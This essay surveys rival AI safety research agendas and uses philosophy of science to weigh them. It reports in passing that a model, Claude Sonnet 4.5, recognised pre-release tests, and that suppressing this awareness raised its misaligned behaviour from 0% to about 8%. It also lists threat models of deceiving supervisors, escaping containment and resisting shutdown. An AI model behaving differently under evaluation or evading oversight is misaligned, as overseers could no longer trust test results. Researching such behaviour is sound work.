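# Managing disagreement among AI safety researchers who pursue rival research agendas

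## Which research agendas compete in AI safety, and what divides them?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially harm that nobody intended. They work in AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. They disagree about what the main danger is, which research would reduce it and what would count as progress.

A research agenda is a programme of work built on shared assumptions about what makes AI dangerous and what would make it safe. Researchers who share an agenda, or a family of related agendas, form a camp. Nobody can yet show which agenda is right, so there is a case for keeping several going. A field can fail to do this through fragmentation, when camps no longer read, review or answer each other's work, or through capture, when a funder, a company or a dominant camp decides what the field studies, for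 reasons other than the merit of the work.

### How many agendas there are

In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research, a small consultancy, tried to list every agenda with recent public output. It sorted about 800 links, mostly papers and blog posts from the year to November 2025, into roughly 70 agendas. Its earlier reviews listed about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers say they looked harder this time, and they estimate that the field has also grown by around 20% a year.

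The Shallow Review mainly divides agendas into black-box work, which studies and shapes a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work, which examines its internals. Other headings cover evaluations, theory, designs meant to be safe by construction, using AI to align other AI, and settings in which many AI systems interact. The reviewers also guessed which of 13 core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple, which the reviewers present as one view of the field among several. The counts below come from the review's *Orthodox Problems* page.

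| Core problem, in plain words | Agendas |
| --- | --- |
| Goals learned in training may carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could deceive its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be catastrophic | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could break the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
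| A contained system might escape | 8 |
| A system that pursues a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| The transition to advanced AI should be fair and should not concentrate power | 4 |
| Humans may be too far behind a superintelligence to bargain with it | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
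| Plans that would work may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The top three problems take 79 of the 128 tags, so the 70 agendas are less varied in their targets than their number suggests.

The review is shallow, as its title says. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and are specialists in almost none of the work. They used only public information, and they acknowledge that they mostly catch work far enough along to become a paper. They left out policy and misuse. They drew the boundaries between agendas using their own judgement. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they tried to have an AI system redraw the categories from the papers, but the results were poor. They asked fifty technical researchers to check the parts nearest to their expertise. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety, paid for the review.

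### Six contrasting agendas

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed agents are and how to make their goals reliable. Its researchers study optimisation, decisions and concepts in terms that would apply to any agent, whatever its hardware or training. They hope to prove which kinds of safety are impossible and which conditions a safe system must meet, and eventually to design systems that stay safe while reflecting on themselves. Their concern is systems far more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research other camps have long disputed, became known for this kind of work. The camp is small; Arb Research lists ten outputs for the year.

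Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside a neural network, so nobody can simply read off why the network gave an answer. Ambitious interpretability researchers want to explain the whole network by breaking it into circuits, small groups of parts that together perform a computation a person can describe. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), measures progress partly by how small the circuits have become. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models they built to be easy to interpret, which Gao concedes makes the comparison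 harder.

Other interpretability researchers have given up on complete explanation, at least for now, and apply the same skills to immediate safety problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's own team had made this change. Its leading example comes from a rival company, Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When an interpretability team weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team used one of the simplest methods available and only partly understood what was going on in the model.

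The largest group works on training methods and oversight. Most of this work is what AI companies do to every model after its basic training: they reward the outputs they want, discourage the rest, and write down the values the model should follow. According to Arb Research, a researcher who thinks this is enough has to believe that today's language models do not seem very dangerous and might develop smoothly into human-level AI, that deception does not come easily to them, and that alignment is easier than the capabilities that would make them a threat. Oversight researchers prepare for models that people can no longer check unaided, for example by having weaker models supervise stronger ones or having two models argue in front of a judge. A related camp assumes that training may have failed, and works on containing and monitoring models so that people can still get useful work from them.

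Evaluations test what models can do and what they tend to do. Supporters argue that companies and regulators cannot choose precautions without knowing which capabilities models have. Evaluators measure, among other things, how long a task a model can finish on its own, whether it has dangerous knowledge of biology, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Critics object that many tests for deception are contrived, and that researchers attribute human motives to models that are only following a dramatic script.

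Work on present social harms began largely outside the camps described so far. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to mid-2010s research on fairness, including findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. Its leading figures include Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Margaret Mitchell, and it has its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its concerns now include the treatment of data workers, energy and water use, and copyright. Justen is something of an outsider to this camp, since Coefficient Giving funds his employer. Arb Research defines AI safety as covering only the unintended effects of future systems, which excludes most of this work and can settle part of the dispute without argument.

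### Four sources of disagreement

An interview study and a survey help locate the disputes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Its counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) has answers from 59 people who were about to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Neither group is a random sample, and both consist of people already worried about catastrophe.

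Oversight research and work on present social harms differ most clearly over what the danger is. Oversight researchers typically fear a capable system that pursues its own goals and deceives the people in charge of it. Researchers on social harms study what companies and governments already do to people with AI. The two groups can still use the same methods. Adam Gleave, one of the 17 interviewees, pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good benchmark for alignment generally.

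The safety researchers interviewed also disagreed with one another about the danger. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

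By 2026 concern about people using AI to seize power had grown, at least among the summit's guests. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize lasting control, while the average answer on misaligned AI leaned very slightly towards fewer resources (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). The result calls for some caution because one commenter complained that widely read memos had promoted the first subject to the guests, although the organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading them. Researchers on present harms also worry about concentrated power, so the two camps may be less divided than their quarrels suggest.

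**One dividing question is how much time is left.** Ajeya Cotra said in her interview that evaluations were likely to give partial safety soon, and could get the field up to 85% of what it needs. Mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer networks) might in principle reach 100%, but only after breakthroughs, and she doubted there was time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic disagreed for a reason unrelated to timing. He thought that only interpretability could robustly rule out deception, so a faster method without it would leave the central danger in place.

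The 2026 respondents' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033, with individual answers ranging from 2027 to 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Expected dates therefore seem to be related to priorities, but a survey cannot establish which influences the other.

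Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five. It would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research progresses more slowly without feedback. A reader who replied to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from the history of science. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within a decade.

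Researchers disagree about whether future AI systems will resemble today's. Work on training methods makes most sense if they will, and agent foundations if they will not, since a theorem about agents in general would still apply if the technology changed. When the interviewer asked whether the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, seven respondents leaned towards yes and four towards no. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that people had earlier expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the exciting system of its day.

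Two of the seven argued, without relying on the forecast, that researchers should study the danger they can see, because they can experiment on language models but not on an unknown successor. Hubinger gave a historical version of this argument, saying that theory was the best available work when there were no capable general models to test, and that this had changed. This is a good reason to do more experiments, but a weaker reason to expect the results to apply to later systems. Gao, himself an experimenter, expects AGI to look very different from current models. He concludes that researchers need to know why a safety method works, so that they have some warning before it stops working.

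**What counts as evidence.** The two interpretability camps fear much the same things and study the same kind of model, so they illustrate this disagreement most clearly. Google DeepMind's team describes its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features that a person may be able to name. For much of 2024, the team measured how faithfully, and with how few features, these tools could reproduce the original activity. Its members later could not say what a somewhat lower error had taught them. They learned more from testing the tools on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. The team cut back the work and now wants ambitious interpretability to be judged by results on tasks too.

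Gao agrees that the field needs feedback but would get it by testing researchers' explanations of the network. Researchers who claim to know what part of a network does can replace that part's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs. On the strictest measures of this kind, every existing technique scores zero. Gao sees room for progress in that result, but a sceptic could see a reason to stop, and the score is consistent with both views.

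Opinion on interpretability's prospects is just as divided. Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works at Google DeepMind, thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. The Stanford essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues the opposite, on the grounds that people designed and built these networks, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) found that 84% of forum voters expected deceptive AI systems to hide from interpretability tools, while a panel of 14 researchers was close to evenly split. Many on that panel work on animal welfare or on risks of extreme suffering, so its responses are weak evidence of what interpretability specialists think.

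Still, neither side wants the other to stop. Google DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it is not asking for that work to end. The two camps disagree about which approach new researchers should take up.

### What depends on the choice

Each additional researcher matters because the field has few. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on shaping models' outputs through training and 30 to 60 work on pragmatic interpretability. At each AI company in its comparison, safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff. There was broad agreement in the memos written for the 2026 summit that the field lacks talent more than money. Funding still determines which small groups can hire, and limited access to models further restricts some of the work. The test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 required access to the internals of an unreleased commercial model,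 so an outside group could have done it only with Anthropic's permission.

Researchers who answered AE Studio's survey generally did not think that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). They predicted very accurately which directions their colleagues favoured, so the gaps in coverage don't obviously come from ignorance of each other's opinions.

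Some camps believe that others do active harm, beyond competing with them for limited resources. Five of the 17 interviewees thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern for safety had played some part in the founding of all three. Anthropic divides people most sharply. According to Justen, critics close to MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, see Anthropic as another company racing to build a technology that it calls dangerous, while people closer to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a cautious developer whose place at the frontier lets it do research and set standards that others could not.

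Other agendas face similar accusations. Three interviewees thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and Belrose argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on weak models. The social-harms camp holds that talk of extinction takes attention from people AI is hurting now. Anyone who accepts one of these criticisms will not see supporting the agenda in question as a sensible hedge.

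AI safety shows some signs of both fragmentation and capture, none of them conclusive. Eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and four thought that many of its members defer to a handful of leaders. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond. The 2026 survey drew a similar complaint from one commenter, who estimated that the summit's guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety and objected to presenting their answers as what the field's leaders believe. Another commenter named five clusters with distinct outlooks, including MIRI, pause campaigners and academic machine learning, and an attendee judged that about half of the five were decently represented. The organisers replied to their critics in public, which they would not have bothered to do in a fully fragmented field. But a funder who read only the survey's headline results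 could easily mistake one camp's priorities for everyone's.

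## What does philosophy of science say about fields with rival schools?

People who work on AI safety often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how sciences settle on a common way of working and later abandon it. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* presents the label as fact and gives a dictionary definition, under which a pre-paradigmatic science has not yet reached consensus about its subject or how to approach it. Dovetail, an agent foundations group, accepts the label in *Pre-paradigmatic* but adds that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

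Calling a field "pre-paradigmatic" suggests that it will eventually have a paradigm. If so, rival agendas are a temporary stage, and researchers might do well to get through it quickly.

### What Kuhn meant

Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and later regretted that readers had missed the narrow sense he cared about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that in this sense, a paradigm is a piece of research so successful that other scientists model their own work on it. Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry is one of Kuhn's examples. Researchers use such a model to find new puzzles, choose ways to attack them and judge the answers. In the wider sense, a paradigm also includes the theories, instruments and values that a scientific community shares.

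Kuhn thought that before a science has a paradigm, rival schools work with different procedures, theories and basic assumptions. They make little progress together because they spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. This period ends when one school solves a problem that the others recognise as their own, and the solution is impressive enough to win over their members. Agreement on theory and method follows because the solution already contains both, so on this account researchers can't reach a paradigm by negotiation.

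Kuhn also thought that people trained in different paradigms have trouble settling their disputes. He called such paradigms incommensurable, a term from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit measures both exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incommensurability. Scientists may disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a good solution. They may observe different things in the same scene, because observation depends partly on prior belief. They may also use the same word in different senses, as Newton and Einstein did with "mass".

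Standards can change because a theory wins. Many seventeenth-century scientists thought poorly of Newton's gravity because it acted at a distance without any mechanism. When Coulomb later proposed his law of electrical attraction, physicists counted its resemblance to Newton's law in its favour. Kuhn concluded that comparing theories is still possible (the diagonal of a square is obviously longer than its side, though the two have no common measure) but harder than philosophers had supposed.

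The interpretability camps have the first problem in a mild form, since researchers can see the same zero scores as a reason to carry on or a reason to stop. The word "alignment" may be an example of the third. Adam Gleave's view that stopping toxic output is a good benchmark for alignment is reasonable if the word means getting a model to do what its developers want, but less convincing to someone who means a property that would persist in a system far more capable than people.

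Scientists share some standards for judging theories. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. Scientists can still disagree about what makes a theory simple, how well a theory meets each standard and how much each standard should count.

In a 1970 postscript, Kuhn suggested that a scientific community spreads its risk when its members apply shared values differently. If every scientist treated each anomaly as a crisis or took up each new theory, nobody would develop any theory far enough to learn what it could do, but if no scientist took such risks, the community would rarely replace a failing theory. Because scientists judge differently, some take up a new theory while others keep developing the old one, without anyone assigning them.

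Kuhn thought that normal research needs strong commitment to a common framework, so his point about risk isn't an argument for permanent rivalry between schools. That point also concerns people who share values and weigh them differently, whereas camps that disagree about what the danger is have less in common.

### Does the label fit AI safety?

Kuhn's description of pre-paradigm science fits AI safety fairly well, though unevenly. No single achievement serves as a model for all the camps, but research within some of them already resembles what Kuhn called normal science. People who run evaluations or look for circuits have familiar tools and puzzles they can reasonably expect to solve. Agent foundations is further from that stage. Dovetail, which works in that area, describes many of its research problems as attempts to find definitions or remove confusion.

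The forecast is harder to defend. Kuhn's schools converge after a success they can all recognise, but many AI safety researchers worry mainly about systems that nobody has built. Sceptics will be persuaded by a method that works on today's models only if they already think the result will carry over to those future systems, and the camps disagree about whether it will. The decisive test may come only when someone runs a much more capable system, and researchers who expect a takeover think a failure then could be impossible to correct.

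The opposite risk is that an impressive success on present models wins over most of the field, as Kuhn describes, but misleads researchers about later models.

The difficulty is easy to overstate, because part of the problem has already arisen in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can recognise tests. Researchers can study this case, and they can also check their predictions against each new generation of models.

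Kuhn's account also doesn't fully fit AI safety because he wrote mainly about sciences that aim to explain nature, in which two incompatible theories can't both be right. Safety researchers want a machine to behave acceptably, and engineers can combine several imperfect methods to achieve that. For example, monitoring a model can still be useful after somebody has explained its circuits. AI safety could therefore succeed without ever acquiring a single paradigm.

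### Lakatos's test, tried on interpretability

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to judge rival schools without waiting for one to win. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he held that scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of laws that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when results go against them.

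Refusing to give up the core can be reasonable. Lakatos pointed out in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that every theory faces known counterexamples from the start, so scientists who dropped each refuted theory would have none left. He discussed the chemist William Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5. A defender could answer that the purified gas might not be one pure substance, and blame the chemists' purification methods. The defender would have been on the right track, since natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with masses close to 35 and 37.

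Lakatos wanted to know whether such repairs amount to progress. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each version has more empirical content than the last, meaning that it rules out more possible observations. It is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. The series is degenerating when researchers only reinterpret their terms to accommodate each failure. Even then, Lakatos thought scientists should not reject a theory until they had a better one.

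Ambitious interpretability is a good candidate for the test because its researchers have revised their protective belt several times. The core is the belief that a network's behaviour comes from parts people can find and understand. Many researchers first hoped that these parts would be single neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To explain this, they proposed that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

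That repair led to a new prediction that a suitable tool could separate the features again. In 2023 Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a sparse autoencoder had split the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. This was progress by Lakatos's standard because the result supported the new prediction.

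In the next stage, Google DeepMind's prediction about unfamiliar data mostly failed. The team also learned little from its long effort to lower reconstruction error, which came uncomfortably close to degeneration.

Gao's group at OpenAI then changed the approach again by building more interpretable models. A critic could call this a retreat, because the claim now covers only models built to suit it, though a supporter could reply that the special models are tools for learning about ordinary ones. The supporter's case would be much stronger if researchers used a circuit found in a special model to predict correctly how an ordinary model handles the same task, before anyone had looked inside it. On the record so far, the programme was progressive in 2023, and its status since then is unclear.

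It is also unclear what would replace it. Pragmatic interpretability researchers get results on safety tasks but do not offer a rival account of how networks work. They could attract most of the field's recruits without providing the better theory that Lakatos required.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and opponent of Lakatos, argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos's test was useless to anyone deciding what to do next, because it judges programmes with hindsight. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so the test can guide decisions only if it has a time limit. But anyone allowed to wait for a programme to recover can ask to wait a little longer, and a cut-off would invite much the same complaint that Lakatos had made against judging theories at once. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards are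 a "verbal ornament" without a time limit.

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos conceded that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as he admits its poor record. He added that journal editors could refuse to publish the scientist's papers and foundations could refuse to fund the work. This moves the decision about whether to continue from the researcher to the funder, but doesn't specify when the funder should refuse.

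Predictions of when AGI will arrive may set a time limit on AI safety research, but they don't help distinguish promising programmes from degenerating ones. If the guests at the 2026 summit are right about the timing, work that could help only decades later is a poor choice in either kind of programme. The guests' dates also varied widely, which leaves plenty of room to wait a little longer.

Keeping a public record of predictions and their results is still useful. If interpretability researchers write down what they expect their next method to achieve, outsiders can at least see how often such predictions fail, though they will have to decide for themselves how many failures are too many.

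### Supporting work that is probably wrong

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan avoided part of this difficulty by distinguishing accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it. Acceptance should depend on a research tradition's whole record, meaning the important problems it has solved weighed against the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it has produced. Pursuit can depend on how fast the tradition is improving, since a young approach may have solved much less than its rival but be catching up quickly. In the early nineteenth century, for instance, a chemist could reasonably work on Dalton's atomic theory without yet believing it.

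A researcher can therefore think an agenda is probably wrong and still work on it, review it fairly or vote to fund it without contradiction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes roughly this position on complete reverse-engineering. Its members have given it up but consider it a reasonable bet for others. Gao's shrinking circuits are a reason for pursuit in Laudan's sense because they show fast improvement from a very low base, in models built for the purpose.

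The distinction also guards against the opposite mistake. A company deciding whether to release a model needs claims it can accept. A monitoring method's promise is a good reason to fund more research on it, but not to rely on it.

Laudan's rule is biased toward agendas that produce measurable results every few months, because their progress is easiest to see. Agent foundations does not produce results that way, but a researcher in that camp could answer that one proof that some kind of safety is impossible would outweigh a great many experiments. Laudan did let important problems count for more, but the camps disagree about which problems are important, so they would repeat their original dispute when choosing the weights.

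The distinction also doesn't help when critics think an agenda does harm. Nora Belrose thinks a pause would set safety research back, so telling her that she can support work towards a pause without believing in one would miss her point.

### Toleration and criticism

Laudan's argument concerns an individual's choice. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes two kinds of benefit that a whole field gains from maintaining several systems of practice.

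The first kind of benefit comes from toleration alone, so a field gets it even if its camps never speak to each other. Nobody can reliably predict which approach will succeed, so having several insures against the failure of any one. Different approaches can also make up for each other's limitations and serve different aims.

The second kind comes from interaction, when researchers combine approaches, borrow from rivals or compete with them. Chang's example is satellite navigation, whose engineers use Newtonian mechanics for the orbits, quantum physics for the atomic clocks and relativity for the corrections. The test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a smaller example from AI safety. Evaluators who didn't use interpretability would have seen only the reassuring 0%.

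Helen Longino, a philosopher at Stanford, is more concerned with how well rivals criticise each other. She thinks that a community's conclusions deserve trust when they have survived effective criticism, and in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she sets four conditions for it:

- **Venues:** critics have recognised places in which to publish objections.
- **Uptake:** researchers respond to criticism and, over time, change their views because of it.
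- **Shared standards:** critics can appeal to public standards that the other side accepts, although the standards are themselves open to criticism.
- **Tempered equality of authority:** expertise may give a person's opinion more weight, but power and money may not.

AI safety meets these conditions unevenly. It has venues, including forums where readers dispute a company's research strategy directly beneath the announcement. Uptake is harder to judge. The organisers of the 2026 survey answered their critics, but that doesn't show that the criticism changed their views. Google DeepMind's team changed course after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but those results came from its own research. The evidence on equality is worrying, given the complaints about deference to a few leaders and the companies' control over access to unreleased models.

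Longino's requirement of shared standards brings back Kuhn's problem. She does not ask for complete agreement, and the two interpretability camps probably have enough in common, since both accept that experiments on models can count against an explanation. It is harder to name a standard that would let an agent foundations researcher and a researcher on present social harms correct each other's work.

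A funder who supported ten isolated camps would have the insurance Chang describes against backing only the wrong one, but the field would lack the criticism Longino describes, because nobody outside a camp would be pointing out its mistakes.

### Dissent that does harm

Dissent can hinder research, as Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), and pluralists can understate this. Climate scientists have had to spend time on objections they had already answered, and personal attacks may have made some of them reluctant to state alarming results plainly.

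Biddle and Leuschner hold that dissent from a claim damages knowledge when four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, that research protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Suppose outside testers warn that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and researchers at the company that developed it publish a rebuttal. A false alarm would mostly hurt the company, while wrongly dismissing a real danger would mostly hurt everyone else and could be disastrous. If the rebuttal leaned towards sparing the company a false alarm, we would have to judge it by whether it broke established standards, but AI safety has few settled standards.

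Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the problem is more general, because no available criterion reliably identifies harmful dissent. Motives are hard to establish, and a critic with bad motives may be right. Valuable dissenters sometimes attack the accepted standards. Judging whether research shifts too much risk onto the public requires value judgements on which reasonable people disagree. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address the reasons bad dissent succeeds, such as conflicts of interest that give the public grounds to distrust scientists.

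This is a strong objection to any rule for excluding people, especially in AI safety, where some camps already accuse others of doing harm. A camp with the power to exclude harmful dissenters would probably use it against a rival first. The objection matters less for ordinary decisions about time and money. A reviewer can turn down a weak proposal without proving bad faith, and a small team can't answer every critic.

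### Pluralism about goals

Lakatos and Laudan wrote mostly about rival approaches to scientific problems. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) extends pluralism to the goals of research. The paper covers AI research as a whole, and Margaret Mitchell, from the social-harms camp, is one of its 16 authors.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues first argue that talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus, because people use the term for different things. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But they cite reporting from December 2024 which suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a quite different threshold, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. They also warn of a "goal lottery", in which a field's goals are set by luck or incentives without good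 scientific or social reasons. Their example is the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning.

They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. In practice, this could mean spreading computing power more evenly across approaches rather than concentrating it on AGI. Their evidence that variety helps comes largely from studies of group problem-solving, some of them formal models, so their case depends on how well those studies match real research.

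They also consider keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better, and they concede that careful definitions might remove some of the problems. They reply in part that people embrace AGI out of a desire for a single unifying vision, which conflicts with pluralism. That reply is not quite enough, since a field can take many routes to one goal. They argue more convincingly that the words "intelligence" and "generality" attract hype, both utopian and dystopian, however cautiously researchers define them.

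AI safety researchers mostly treat AGI as a danger to prepare for, but the complaint about definitions applies to them too. Some of their disagreements about when AGI will arrive may really be about what would count as AGI. Predictions about specific capabilities would help to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make one exception in a footnote, where they write that strong consensus may become crucial when people have to coordinate collective action, as in the climate crisis. A researcher who expects misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe would say that AI safety is such a case. Even if that is right, researchers could agree on the goal without agreeing on the method, just as governments can agree to limit warming while their engineers work on both solar and nuclear power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give no test for when consensus has become necessary,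 but they advise researchers not to begin by assuming that it is.

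## Why should anyone work on an agenda that looks less likely to succeed?

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it shows that a researcher can work on an agenda without believing in it. But it gives no reason to take up an agenda that looks worse than its rival and isn't catching up. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered one in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), based on the needs of the research community as a whole.

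### The best choice for one researcher and for the field

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. Each choice is sensible, but together they leave nobody building models. Only model-building would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

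Kitcher turned the story into a model of the division of cognitive labour, the way a research community spreads its members over different approaches to a problem. Each method's chance of success is zero when nobody uses it, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling, because extra work can't make up for a method that doesn't suit the problem. Once many people are using the better method, another person would add almost nothing to its chance of success but could add much more to the worse method's. Kitcher found that a community should divide if it is large, if the methods respond quickly to extra effort, or if the two ceilings are close together.

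He considered Laudan's distinction as a solution but wasn't satisfied. Someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to pursue a theory that is probably false. Working on the weaker theory becomes reasonable when other people are already working on the stronger one and she cares whether the whole community gets the answer.

### An illustration with 100 researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. A field has 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B. An agenda with n researchers succeeds with probability q(1 − exp(−kn)), one of the curves Kitcher used. The ceiling q is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and k measures how much each researcher adds. With k = 0.05, an agenda's chance of success is well below its ceiling with a handful of researchers and almost reaches it with 100.

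If everyone works on A, the field has a 49.7% chance of success, which is nearly A's ceiling. Moving half of them to B lowers A's chance only to 45.9% and gives B a 27.5% chance. If the agendas fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.459)(1 − 0.275), or 60.8%. The best split, about 58 to 42, gives 61.1%, so having a substantial group on each agenda matters much more than the exact proportions.

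A researcher who simply joins the likelier agenda will always choose A, and so will the other 99.

### How credit moves people

Kitcher suggested that ambition could lead some researchers to work on the less promising agenda when good intentions don't. Suppose that the researchers on a successful agenda share the credit equally. While all 100 work on A, each can expect about 0.5% of the credit for a success. The first person to switch to B would have only a 1.5% chance of success but would get all the credit, so switching triples their expected credit. Others follow until about 66 people work on A and 34 on B, when nobody would gain by switching. Although each researcher considers only their own credit, the field's chance of success is then 60.9%, close to the best possible.

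The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used the same kind of reasoning to explain the priority rule, a custom that can look unfair because the first scientist to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close rivals were. Strevens argued that the rule suits research because making the same discovery again usually brings society little extra benefit. The rule also makes a crowded approach less attractive, since each newcomer is less likely to get there first.

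The rule still draws more people to the likelier agenda. If only the first agenda to succeed earned credit in the example, and each was equally likely to be first when both worked, about 71 people would choose A. That split is good enough if the field needs only one success. In AI safety, though, a second working method could be valuable, because developers may have to combine several imperfect safeguards. If a second success were worth as much as the first, the best split would be 55 to 45, and credit for priority would leave B with far fewer people than that.

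Credit can also fail to draw researchers to an approach that needs a critical mass. Kitcher tried a second curve, on which the first few researchers achieve little, the next ones a lot, and latecomers little again. Nobody on A then gains by leaving alone, even if twenty people could gain by leaving together. His remedy was a laboratory director who can take a whole team along, which he called "a certain amount of local autocracy". Strevens examined other failures in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), including ways one programme ends up with far more researchers than it can use.

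The sharpest criticism of both accounts is about how much researchers have to know about each other's work. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with the same maximum chance of success. Each scientist was rewarded for how much they added to their project's chance of success. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, more of them worked on the harder project, which needed more people. The scientists were then placed at random on a grid of 35 by 35 units, with a limit on how far each could see. They needed a radius of about 24 units to see everyone. At 12 or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who saw few colleagues overestimated how much the easier project still needed them.

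This is less worrying for AI safety than for a large field. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that members of a small, close-knit field may know roughly who is working on what, and in AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers predicted their colleagues' preferences very accurately.

Muldoon and Weisberg's other test is closer to the problem AI safety faces, because it let scientists disagree about how easy each project was, while keeping their average opinion correct. In the main runs, between 1% and 7% of the 500 scientists chose the wrong project, and it was always the easier one. With only 50 scientists, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project. So a small field left to itself will not necessarily neglect its difficult agendas.

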